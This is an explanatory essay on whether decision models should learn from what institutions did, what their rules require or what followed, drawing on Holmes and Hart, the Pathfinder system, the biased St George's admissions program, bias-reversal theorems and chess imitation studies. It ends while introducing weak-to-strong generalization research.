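# Learning what institutions do versus what their rules say they should do

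## What a model can be trained to match

Courts, employers, benefits offices and medical schools decide individual cases under general rules, and for more than half a century people have built computer programs to make such decisions or help with them. Most of these programs now learn from examples. A developer collects past cases, gives each one a label stating the answer the program should give, and trains the program, called a model, by adjusting it until its answers come close to the labels. A model learns whatever its labels record, so the developer has to choose whether they record what the institution did, what its rules required, or what happened to the people concerned.

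An invented benefit claim shows how much these can differ. A city pays a one-off grant to tenants who fall behind on rent after a sudden loss of income. Tenants must apply within 28 days, or later if they have a "good reason" for the delay. A warehouse worker loses her job, spends three weeks in hospital and applies on day 40. The officer, who has sixty files to clear, sees the date and refuses. A senior reviewer checks the same file against the rule and concludes that the hospital stay was a good reason and that the city owed her the grant. Six months later the worker is still in her flat, because her sister lent her money for the rent.

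The file can now have any of three labels. "Refuse" records what the decision-maker did, a descriptive target. "Grant" records a judgment of the correct decision under the rule, a normative target. "Still housed" records what happened afterwards, an outcome target. A model trained on many labels of the first kind predicts what officers will decide. One trained on the reviewer's labels applies the rule as the reviewer reads it, and one trained on the housing records estimates who will keep a home. The rule does not depend on that estimate, since having a sister with savings does not affect eligibility for the grant. Knowing that the worker kept her home after a refusal also does not tell us what the grant would have done for her. In some settings, such as medical school admissions, the outcome is missing for everyone the institution turned away, which is called the problem of selective labels.

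Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the choices in a record of behaviour. In a common version, the model takes a file as input and gives a probability to each possible decision. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the decision the officer made, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. For files that the model can't tell apart, the penalty is lowest when its probability of "grant" equals the share of those claims that officers granted. If they granted 30 out of 100 late claims with a hospital stay, the best answer is 0.3, whatever "good reason" means. If the city lets the model decide by always taking the more probable answer, all 100 claims are refused.

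### Noise and shared error

Taking the more probable answer works like a majority vote among the officers. A vote reduces noise, which is error that varies at random between decision-makers or occasions. Suppose that each of nine officers gets a certain kind of claim wrong 20% of the time, independently of the rest. A majority of the nine is then wrong only about 2% of the time. But a vote aggravates shared error, which is error that most decision-makers make in the same direction. Suppose the office habitually treats day 28 as an absolute deadline, so that each officer wrongly refuses a late claim with a good excuse 70% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 90% of the time, more often than a typical officer.

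A formula expresses the same point for decisions that are amounts, such as the size of an award. If every decision-maker is off by the same amount b, and each adds independent noise with variance σ², then the average of n decisions has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. Averaging more decisions reduces σ²/n but does not change b².

Whether an error counts as noise also depends on the information the model is given. If an officer is stricter on Fridays, this adds noise to a record without dates, but a model trained on a record with dates can learn to be stricter on Fridays too.

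Agreement among decision-makers does not show whether they are right, because nine officers who all refuse may share the same bad habit. Finding out requires evidence from outside the record of decisions, such as a careful reading of the rule or a check on what happened later.

"Descriptive" has several senses in the literature. Decision analysts use it for how people reason without help from formal theory. Legal philosophers use it for a theory that explains what law is without defending it. Some machine-learning papers use "descriptive label" for the answer to a question about a feature of an item, such as whether a skirt is short. Below, "factual label" means an answer of that kind, and "descriptive target" always means a record of what a decision-maker did.

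### Law as a forecast and law as a guide

Lawyers were arguing over the first two targets long before anyone could train a model on either. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the object of legal study is prediction. People pay lawyers because they want to know when the courts will use the force of the state against them. Holmes asked his audience to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man wants to know how the courts of Massachusetts are likely to rule, and has no use for the axioms from which a textbook deduces the law. Holmes agreed with him, and said that by the law he meant only "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this account, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things.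 *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture for the essay's centenary, calls this Holmes's prediction theory of law. Holmes denied that it was cynical, because he wanted lawyers to set morality aside only for the purpose of learning their trade.

One of Holmes's examples is a client who wore a white hat when he made a contract. His lawyer doesn't mention the hat, because the court will act in the same way whatever the client had on his head. A model that learns from decisions ignores the hat for the same reason. If judges did rule against men in white hats, the bad man's lawyer would have to mention the hat and the model would have to use it, but the hat would still be irrelevant under a normative target.

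*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Holmes's definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do, and measures how accurate such predictions can be. Its model used the record at each filing in 102,721 American civil cases to forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, while always predicting a loss would have been right for 44% of the cases in the whole sample. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95–97% of the time. Richer information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for the predictable cases but did little for the rest.

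Holmes had an explanation for the hard remainder. Judges write in the language of logic, but anyone can give any conclusion a logical form. Holmes thought the decision actually rests on a judgment about the relative worth of competing policies, often one that the judge has never put into words. Two judges can therefore disagree without either making an error in logic. If he was right, a record of decisions reflects policy judgments that are missing from the text of the rules.

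Roscoe Pound gave the gap between text and practice its usual name in a 1910 article, "Law in Books and Law in Action". According to the abstract of a French translation, *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2022), law in books is the written statutes, which Pound thought often too harsh or inadequate and sometimes out of date, and law in action is the way courts tend to interpret and apply them. A model that learns from decisions learns law in action, which includes both the way Pound's courts soften harsh statutes and the bad habit of the officer in the invented claim, who applies a lenient rule harshly.

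The best-known reply to Holmes came from the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who admired him for being "always wrong clearly" when he was wrong (Hart, 1958). In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that a spectator can treat a rule as a forecast that judges will punish people who break it. A judge cannot, because the judge takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for punishing. Asking only "what am I likely to decide?" would not help a judge decide. In a later chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart argued that an older theory failed because of the same gap, since the ideas of orders, obedience, habits and threats do not add up to the idea of a rule.

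An official's decision can be final and still be wrong. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of the book, Hart compared courts with the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling may be final, but the scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose to announce, it would be a different game.

Holmes and Hart can both be right, as long as one person forecasts and another decides. A descriptive target suits a model that tells a client what to expect, as Holmes's lawyer did. Hart's objection applies when an institution uses the same model to decide cases. The model's forecasts then become the decisions, and the next round of training data contains its own output.

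### The same choice in expert systems

Builders of medical software faced this choice in the 1980s. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to one class of decisions. Heckerman (1991) writes in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that traditional expert systems mimic the recommendations of experts and so tend to duplicate their errors. He wanted advice free from many of the "stereotypic errors" that both experts and nonexperts make under uncertainty.

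His alternative was the "normative expert system". *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes one called Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph node. A pathologist can go wrong by missing a feature under the microscope or by weighing the features badly, and Pathfinder mostly helped with the weighing. An expert stated how probable each feature was given each of more than 60 diseases. The program then used Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each disease was given the features observed. Under the theorem, that probability is proportional to the probability of the features given the disease, multiplied by the probability of the disease before any features are observed.

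"Normative" has a narrower meaning here than in "normative target". The standard Heckerman had in mind was decision theory, which combines the rules of probability with the principle of choosing the option with the highest expected benefit. Decision theory can correct an expert's reasoning but not what the expert believes about lymph nodes. For example, Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, report that Nathwani, the expert, had said that certain clusters of cells never appear in most of the diseases. While evaluating an early version of Pathfinder, he saw small numbers of them in unexpected places, watched for them in his daily work for a year, and then revised his probabilities.

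To test the later version of Pathfinder on 53 cases, the researchers needed a correct diagnosis for each. They could have used the disease the patient turned out to have, an outcome target, but they saw two problems with it. Suppose the evidence supports Hodgkin's disease with probability 0.7 and mononucleosis with probability 0.3, and the patient has mononucleosis. A program that gave exactly those probabilities would score worse than one that overrated mononucleosis, even though its reasoning was correct. This effect averages out over many cases. They considered the second problem more serious: the established diagnosis rested on what experts had seen, while the program worked from features entered by a less specialised pathologist, who had missed or misread some. So Nathwani looked at the same list of features as the program and stated what one ought to conclude from it, which is a normative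 label. Pathfinder's best diagnosis matched his in 50 of the 53 cases. But Nathwani had also supplied the program's probabilities, so the score measures agreement with one man. And because any disagreement with him counted as an error, the test could not have shown Pathfinder doing better than its expert.

### The case for each target

The best argument for learning from practice is that people know more than they can write down. Heckerman and Nathwani found that experts at the microscope typically see many features at once and reach a diagnosis immediately, but when asked to list what they saw, they report mostly the features that confirm it. A rulebook compiled from such lists would leave out much of their skill, whereas a record of their diagnoses at least contains its results. Practice also gives vague words a clearer meaning. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a broken phone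 is a "good reason" for a late claim, but an office that has handled ten thousand claims has an answer, and tenants and their advisers may have come to rely on it.

Examples can leave the rule behind them unclear, though. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, moved slowly, or put the hat under the seat. A thousand examples would narrow the possibilities but might not leave just one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) likens precedent to training data and notes that past cases may support several rules equally well.

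The main argument for the normative target is accountability. The refused tenant can appeal on the ground that three weeks in hospital is a good reason. The city cannot reply that its officers usually refuse such claims, because they are bound by the rule. Normative labels can also identify an error that every decision in the record repeats. But to produce them, a competent person has to reread each file and form a judgment, while the descriptive labels are already in the archive.

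An outcome target directly measures what the institution is meant to achieve. If the grant exists to prevent evictions, counting evictions may show that both the officers' decisions and the rule serve that purpose poorly. But an outcome target leaves out whatever nobody recorded, and it gives no weight to a tenant's entitlement when paying her would have made no difference to the outcome.

All this assumes that there is a correct decision for the normative label to record, which is disputed. Hart argued that general words have an "open texture". For example, a rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but its drafter may never have thought about a child's electric toy car, so an official who encounters one has to choose between quiet and the child's pleasure. Hart also denied that every case under a standard such as a "fair rate" has one uniquely correct answer. Caputo adds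 that a decision-maker who goes beyond precedent draws on values, so someone must decide whose values to use.

The Pathfinder team faced a small version of this problem. One expert called a certain type of cell "rare" when a 4-square-centimetre section held one to five of them, and another when it held one to ten. The project's four experts argued over such cases and agreed on a single definition in most of them. Where they could not agree, Nathwani picked one. A normative label is also a person's decision, and its value depends on who made it and what question they were answering. This also applies to reward models, which are trained on people's choices between two chatbot answers to predict which one they would prefer. The same person can choose differently when asked "which do you like?" than when asked "which follows the rule?"

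## St George's medical school: copying an admissions panel

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a computer program to screen applicants. He was one of the assessors who read application forms and decided whom to interview. About three-quarters of applicants were rejected at this stage, while about 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most people's chances depended on how an assessor read the form. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen mainly wanted to save time. He also hoped to make the process fairer by removing inconsistencies in how staff judged applicants.

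Franglen studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, wrote rules that turned each form into a score, and changed the rules until the scores came close to the panel's own gradings. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that the correlation between the two was 90–95% by 1979. The school ran the program alongside human assessors that year, and by 1982 used it for all initial screening. Franglen appears to have adjusted the rules himself, whereas a developer today would leave that to a training algorithm. But his target was descriptive, as it is in imitation learning, because he was trying to reproduce the panel's decisions.

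The application form came from the Universities Central Council on Admissions, the national body that handled university applications, and did not ask about race, so the program classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act, later found that a non-European name could bring a penalty of 15 points and that women received an average penalty of three points. IEEE Spectrum describes these points as taken off, but Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's who saw the program running, remembers that low scores were the good ones. He asked an administrator to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19, which meant an interview. The administrator then changed the same applicant to a non-Caucasian woman, and the score was 37, which meant rejection.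 The difference of 18 points equals the sum of the two penalties, so the two accounts agree on the size of the penalties but differ on whether the points were added or subtracted.

### What 90 to 95 percent agreement could show

The school's administrators took the match with the panel as proof that the program could replace it. Lowry and Macpherson concluded from the same figure that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The normative target was not in dispute, at least on race, because the law forbade the school to count an applicant's race against them. The panel had been doing so anyway, and Franglen had judged his program by how closely it matched the panel.

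A high rate of agreement could not have revealed the problem. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Suppose a panel refuses 60 applicants for these reasons and interviews 60 others instead. A program that matched the panel except for this bias would make a different decision on 120 of the 2,000 applicants. It would still agree with the panel 94% of the time, within the 90–95% range that satisfied the school, and a program that copied the bias as well would have scored higher. (This arithmetic treats the 90–95% as a rate of agreement, as IEEE Spectrum does. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation.) The test of Pathfinder against its own expert had a similar weakness.

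The school interviewed only about a quarter of its 2,000 applicants, or roughly 500 people, so 60 lost interviews would be about one in eight.

The program removed some noise, because it gave the same form the same score every time, but it kept the error that the assessors shared. An applicant with a non-European name might once have happened to get an assessor who ignored names, but after 1982 the program penalized everyone it classed as non-Caucasian.

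### How the bias came to light

Several people at St George's had a chance to stop the program earlier. Some staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants and carried out an internal review, which showed that the rules used name and place of birth. Franglen told them that he had derived the rules from earlier admissions data and that the effect on selection would be marginal. In 1984 William Evans, the junior administrator who operated the program, also raised concerns. Collier, quoting a confidential internal memo, writes that Evans's manager told him to keep the matter quiet "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that the school later said it had not known about the racial element and that nobody had raised it when the program came up for review. The school's account is hard to reconcile with the internal review.

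Collier was already known for his interest in discrimination. He and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at St George's, had gone through the names of students taking their final examinations at 11 London medical schools in 1982, 1983 and 1984. They sorted the names into European and non-European, counted doubtful names as European, and checked photographs where possible, according to Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*. In their 1986 paper, they accused London schools of racial and sexual discrimination.

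In November of that year Collier happened to walk past an office where Evans was processing application forms. He saw questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to change the answers, which produced the scores of 19 and 37. When Franglen came in, Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop at once. Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." The next day Burke and Collier wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality.

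The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions but decided not to serve a formal notice. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that nobody have sole responsibility for any stage.

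The program made the discrimination easier to prove. A panel member who marks down a foreign name may leave no trace of it or even be unaware of doing it. Franglen's rules expressed the penalty as a number, and anyone with access to the computer could change one entry on a form and see how the score changed. IEEE Spectrum suggests that other British universities discriminated in the same period and that St George's was caught because its bias was in a program.

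### A good record on intake

St George's had a higher proportion of students with non-European names than most of its neighbours. The figure was about 12%, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what was happening at the other schools.

Younge attributes the high figure to clearing, the process that fills university places still vacant after the school-leaving exam results come out. Of the non-Caucasian students at St George's, 37% had entered this way, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. Those non-Caucasian students had got the grades and entered by a route that did not depend on the program's score. The school could therefore have both a biased screening process and a relatively diverse student body.

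The share of minority students is weak evidence about whether admissions are fair unless it is compared with the share among applicants, and nobody collected that figure in the 1980s. The commission asked for a question on racial origin to be added to the national application form, and monitoring began in 1990. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minority applicants required the form to identify them.

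### Why the program kept the bias

Franglen could have used an outcome target, the students' later exam results, as the program's label instead of the panel's choices. The school had those results, but only for students the panel had chosen, so the panel's bias could still have affected the program. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) used a mathematical model to examine the claim that biased data produces biased predictions, and found that the choice of label can reverse the effect of the bias.

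Their model starts from the problem of selective labels, which extends well beyond admissions. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

The decision-maker in the model estimates each person's chance of success and selects everyone whose chance reaches a threshold. A biased decision-maker estimates these chances correctly but sets a different threshold for one group. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, because the decision-maker acts as if choosing someone from that group had an added drawback. St George's program fits this description quite well, because adding 15 points to the score of everyone in a group and then using a single cut-off for all has the same effect as a stricter cut-off for that group.

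The model also assumes that the decision-maker uses information that is not in the data. Rambachan and Roth call this information "unobservables". It might include an applicant's manner in an interview or, in a street search, an officer's impression of how the pedestrian was behaving.

For admissions, the rule can be written as follows. Let X stand for the recorded features of an applicant and U for the unrecorded ones. R is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and Y is 1 if the applicant would succeed and 0 if not. The panel admits an applicant when

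E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

The left side is the applicant's chance of success given everything the panel sees. On the right, c is the ordinary threshold and τ (tau) is the extra amount the panel demands from the disadvantaged group. A larger τ means a more biased panel. Rambachan and Roth state their theorems for police searches, where bias lowers the threshold because a search is a burden. They then show that the result for outcomes also holds for hiring and admissions if the sign of τ is changed.

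Theorem 1 is about a model trained to predict success using only the people selected. In the admissions version, its prediction for the disadvantaged group rises or stays the same as the panel becomes more biased against that group, while its prediction for everyone else does not change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

The proof is short. Take all the applicants from the disadvantaged group who look identical on paper, and let m be their average chance of success. Each person's real chance differs from m by some amount d, which depends on the unrecorded features. The panel admits those for whom m + d is at least c + τ, so the average chance among the admitted is

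m + E[d | d ≥ c + τ − m]

Raising τ removes the admitted applicants with the lowest d, so the average d of those who remain cannot go down. A harsh panel admits only the strongest members of the group, and a model trained on their results overestimates the strength of the group as a whole.

Theorem 2 is about a model trained on all applicants to predict the panel's decision, as Franglen's program in effect was. When the panel raises its threshold for a group, it admits either the same share of that group or a smaller one. The model's predictions follow that share, so the model reproduces the panel's bias.

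Theorem 3 covers a label that is easy to mistake for an outcome. A developer may fill in the missing results by counting everyone who was not selected as a failure, which Rambachan and Roth describe as common in certain medical applications. A hospital might, for instance, record untested patients as not having the disease. Under this label the model inherits the bias too, because each extra rejection adds a failure to the group's record. Rambachan and Roth trace the difference to whether the bias changes the labels. It does when the model predicts decisions or when the rejected are counted as failures. When the model predicts success among the selected, the labels are correct and the bias only changes whose labels are in the data.

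### An example with three labels

Suppose a school has 600 applicants, 300 in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, 100 people have a 0.2 chance of completing the course, 100 have a 0.6 chance and 100 have a 0.9 chance. The panel can tell these people apart, but the data record only each applicant's group. The panel admits members of group A whose chance is at least 0.5 and members of group B whose chance is at least 0.8.

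The panel therefore admits 200 people from group A, of whom 150 are expected to succeed (60 from the middle band and 90 from the top). It admits only the top 100 from group B, and 90 of them are expected to succeed. The table gives a model's prediction for each group under each label. The last column shows what the model would predict for group B if the panel had used the 0.5 threshold for everyone.

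| Label | Training cases | Group A | Group B | Group B with a fair panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted or rejected | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Succeeded or failed | Admitted applicants only | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Succeeded or failed, with rejected applicants counted as failures | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A school would put group A ahead if it ranked new applicants by the first or third model, and group B ahead if it used the second. All three models come from the same panel decisions, and the two groups are equally able.

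All three predictions are wrong, however. The true average chance of success is 0.57 in both groups (the mean of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9). The model trained on success overstates it for group A and even more for group B. A school that trusted the 0.90 prediction and admitted all 300 members of group B would expect 270 of them to complete the course, but only about 170 would.

Reversal can therefore be costly for an institution that relies on it. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the two main options for a firm that hires from a disadvantaged group using data left behind by a prejudiced decision-maker. The firm can use the records of those hired to predict which applicants are qualified, or it can predict which applicants the decision-maker would have hired. Jin proves that both options bring the same average profit at exactly one level of prejudice. Below that level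 the firm does better by predicting qualification, and above it by predicting the old decisions. This is because the few people hired by a very prejudiced decision-maker were exceptional, and a model trained on them gives high scores even to weak applicants. The result concerns only the firm's profits, and above that level the more profitable model is also the one that passes on the prejudice.

### A simulation with police searches

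Rambachan and Roth checked their theorems on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police stopped, questioned and sometimes searched people on the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used only stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, because without one nobody knows whether the person was carrying contraband.

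The officers had noted a reason for each stop, such as that the person was carrying a suspicious object. Rambachan and Roth treated these reasons as the information that an officer has and a developer lacks. They split the searches at random into two parts and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to one part. The regression estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband from their age, gender, build and race, the time and place of the stop, and the officer's reasons.

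They then used those estimates to create biased data from the other part. They set one threshold for African Americans and another for white people, and treated a search as if it had never happened when the person's estimated chance did not exceed their group's threshold. Moving the two thresholds apart made the simulated police more biased. Half of the searches always remained, and African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of those.

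Finally, they trained models on each version of the data, this time without the officers' reasons, and counted the African Americans in the higher-scoring half of the population. As the bias grew, that number fell for the model trained to predict contraband among people searched, but rose for the model trained to predict searches and for the one trained with everyone not searched counted as carrying nothing. All three results match the theorems.

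The simulation shows that the effects appear in a finite set of real records with an ordinary statistical method, which the theorems alone do not guarantee. It can't show whether New York's officers were biased in this way, since Rambachan and Roth set the thresholds themselves. Real officers had also chosen to search everyone in the data, so any bias in those choices is present in every version.

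### When the reversal fails

Theorem 1 compares a group with itself, under a more biased and a less biased decision-maker. It does not guarantee that the group will score higher than another group, and it depends on the decision-maker judging individuals well. Suppose the panel in the example cannot judge group B's applications, perhaps because it does not recognise their schools, and admits 100 of them at random. It admits as many people from group B as before, but their average chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.57. A model trained on the results of admitted students would predict 0.57 for group B and 0.75 for group A, so group B would come second under every label in the table. Rambachan and Roth show that Theorem 1 survives random error in the decision-maker's estimates, such as inconsistent recruiters might make, if the error is unrelated to a person's real chance of success and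 meets a technical condition. But they warn that stereotypes, or estimates that are noisier for one group than for another, may lead to different conclusions.

The outcome must also be measured without bias. This condition would not hold if police officers planted evidence on African Americans or ignored what they found on white people, or if medical school examiners unfairly marked some students down. In the example, if examiners wrongly fail more than one in six of the group B students who should pass, group B's recorded success rate drops from 0.90 to below group A's 0.75.

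Whether this happens in medicine is disputed. *Performance of ethnic minority versus White doctors in the MRCGP assessment 2016–2021* describes a long argument about ethnic differences in results on the exams that license British family doctors. Esmail and Roberts had suggested that racial bias in the clinical skills test might be one cause of failure. A judicial review in 2014 and a later review of the research found no evidence of racial discrimination, and the causes of the gap remain poorly understood. Anyone who trained an admissions model on these results would be taking a side in that argument, perhaps without realizing it.

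If the data contain everything the panel saw, the reversal disappears for a different reason. If the school's records in the example included each applicant's band, a model would correctly predict 0.9 for the top band in both groups and 0.6 for the middle band in group A. It would have no results for the middle band in group B, because the panel never admitted those applicants.

The effect can also hurt a group that an institution is trying to help. If the panel lowered its threshold for group B until it admitted everyone in it, the group's students would have an average success rate of 0.57. The model would then rank group B below group A, where the panel still admits only people whose chance of success is at least 0.5. Rambachan and Roth point out that affirmative action can have this result.

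Removing group membership from the data is a common proposal, and in many settings the law may require it. The effect depends on how much the other features reveal about the group. St George's forms didn't ask about race, but the program could sort applicants by race using their surnames and birthplaces. If the remaining features reveal the group perfectly, removing the label changes nothing and the theorems still hold. If they reveal nothing, as in the example once the group label is gone, a model has to give everyone the same score. Trained on the admitted students, it would predict 0.80 for all 600 applicants, which treats the groups equally but is still too high. Rambachan and Roth show that between these extremes, the gap between the groups can move in either direction, depending on which people the biased decisions add to the data or remove from it.

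All of this assumes that the developer doesn't try to correct for the missing outcomes. Correcting for them is difficult because the school has results only for the students it admitted. In the example, those records would look the same whether the rejected members of group B had no chance of success or nearly all of them would have succeeded. The school would need evidence that didn't depend on the panel's choices, which it could get by admitting a few applicants at random and following their progress. St George's may already have had a little of this evidence. Some of the students who came in through clearing had presumably been rejected on the basis of their application forms, so Franglen could have learned something from their later results about the people his program was rejecting, though only about those who had done well in their school exams.

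## Chess players: when an imitator outperforms the people it copies

The program at St George's removed some of the noise in the panel's decisions but kept the panel's bias. There is no good way to measure how much removing noise improves admissions, because people don't agree on how to score a decision. Chess moves are easier to score, because better ones win more games. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model that only imitates players can beat the best of them.

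Zhang and colleagues used data from Lichess, a free chess website with public records of about a billion games from January to October 2023. Lichess gives every player a rating, and under the usual formula someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500.

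Each model had 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It was trained to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text included the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The training target was descriptive because it was the move the player had made, even when that move was a blunder.

The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. They also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely move. At temperature 1, a model draws moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. At temperatures near 0, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both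 played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from. The model limited to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

### Why the temperature matters

At temperature 1 no such model can beat its best teacher, at least in the simple setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse. Suppose there are k players, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that player i makes move y in position x. With unlimited data, training brings the model to the average of the players:

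f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Now score every move by how good it is, and let R be a player's average score. Because the model draws its moves from the players in equal shares, its score is the average of theirs:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model does no better than the best player. This is their Proposition 1.

Lowering the temperature makes the model choose its most probable move more often. A common formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two players each find the good move 40% of the time, and otherwise one of them loses a rook and the other loses a bishop. A model trained equally on both learns their average, which gives the good move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. At temperature 1 the model plays the good move 40%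 of the time, as the players do. At temperature 0.1 it plays it about 90% of the time, and near 0 almost always.

Zhang and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most likely move, or is split equally if several tie. They call this a majority vote, although the winning move only needs more votes than any other single move. They also prove that the vote outperforms every player it learns from in two cases: when a single player knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, and when several players each play perfectly in one kind of position and randomly elsewhere. In both cases the errors are spread evenly over the possible moves, so the best move is still the most likely.

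The improvement in play came disproportionately from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model limited to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players lose. They often play reasonably until one bad blunder, and other players in the same position would have blundered differently or not at all.

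Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, whereas a 1500 player is not just a 2000 player with slips. The stronger players may get things wrong because nobody at their level understands them. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Choices varied most in the data limited to ratings up to 1000 and least in the data limited to ratings up to 1500. This agrees with the theory, but the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat, and three datasets are too few to show that variety was the cause. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence of a model finding ideas that the players it copied could not.

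### When most teachers make the same mistake

The vote can also make things worse. Suppose 60% of the teachers always make the same mistake in a certain position, while the other 40% always play the right move. A model at temperature 1 makes the mistake 60% of the time, but if it always picks the most likely move, it makes the mistake every time.

| What the teachers do | Errors at temperature 1 | Errors when taking the likeliest answer |
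|---|---|---|
| 40% are right, 15% make each of four different mistakes | 60% | 0% |
| 40% are right, 60% make the same mistake | 60% | 100% |
| 60% are right, 40% make the same mistake | 40% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same error rate but opposite results, because the outcome depends on whether the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

This makes chess a favourable case. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so mistakes can be spread across many of them. An official who grants or refuses a claim can be wrong in only one way. If more than half of officers get a certain kind of claim wrong, those officers all give the same wrong answer, even if their reasons differ. A model trained on thousands of such decisions acts like a much larger panel than the nine officers in the opening example, and its error rate on such claims approaches 100%.

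The model's own probabilities give no warning, so a developer who lowers the temperature is betting on the majority.

### Selecting and combining what the teachers know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to outperform one's sources. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. To study all three, the researchers built a large network of facts about invented people and places, which no existing model could have known. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained language models on short paragraphs by these experts, then had the models complete factual sentences.

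In the skill denoising setting, the experts made independent errors. A model that imitated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, which makes a majority vote unreliable. A model can still do well through skill selection, which works when the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about codes, while a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the sentences about law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of those about codes, a model that samples from their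 writing scores 90% even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy by learning from experts who each knew 10% or even 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

Whether an institution's records have this property depends on how it assigns work. A tribunal's records have it if tax cases go to tax specialists. If a benefits office gives each file to the next free officer, the officer who understands hospital stays sees no more of those claims than anyone else, so the office's records lack the property.

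In skill generalization, a model answers a question that none of its sources could answer. One expert might know where an inventor was born, and another might know who governs that town, but neither can name the governor of the inventor's birthplace. A model with about a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. Some expert still had to know each piece, and none of the three routes lets a model recover a fact that every source got wrong.

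### A strong student with a weak supervisor

The chess models learned only from the games of the players they copied. A language model already trained on much of the internet may contain more information about a task than the people who label its examples have, and further training might bring that information out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human labelers. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

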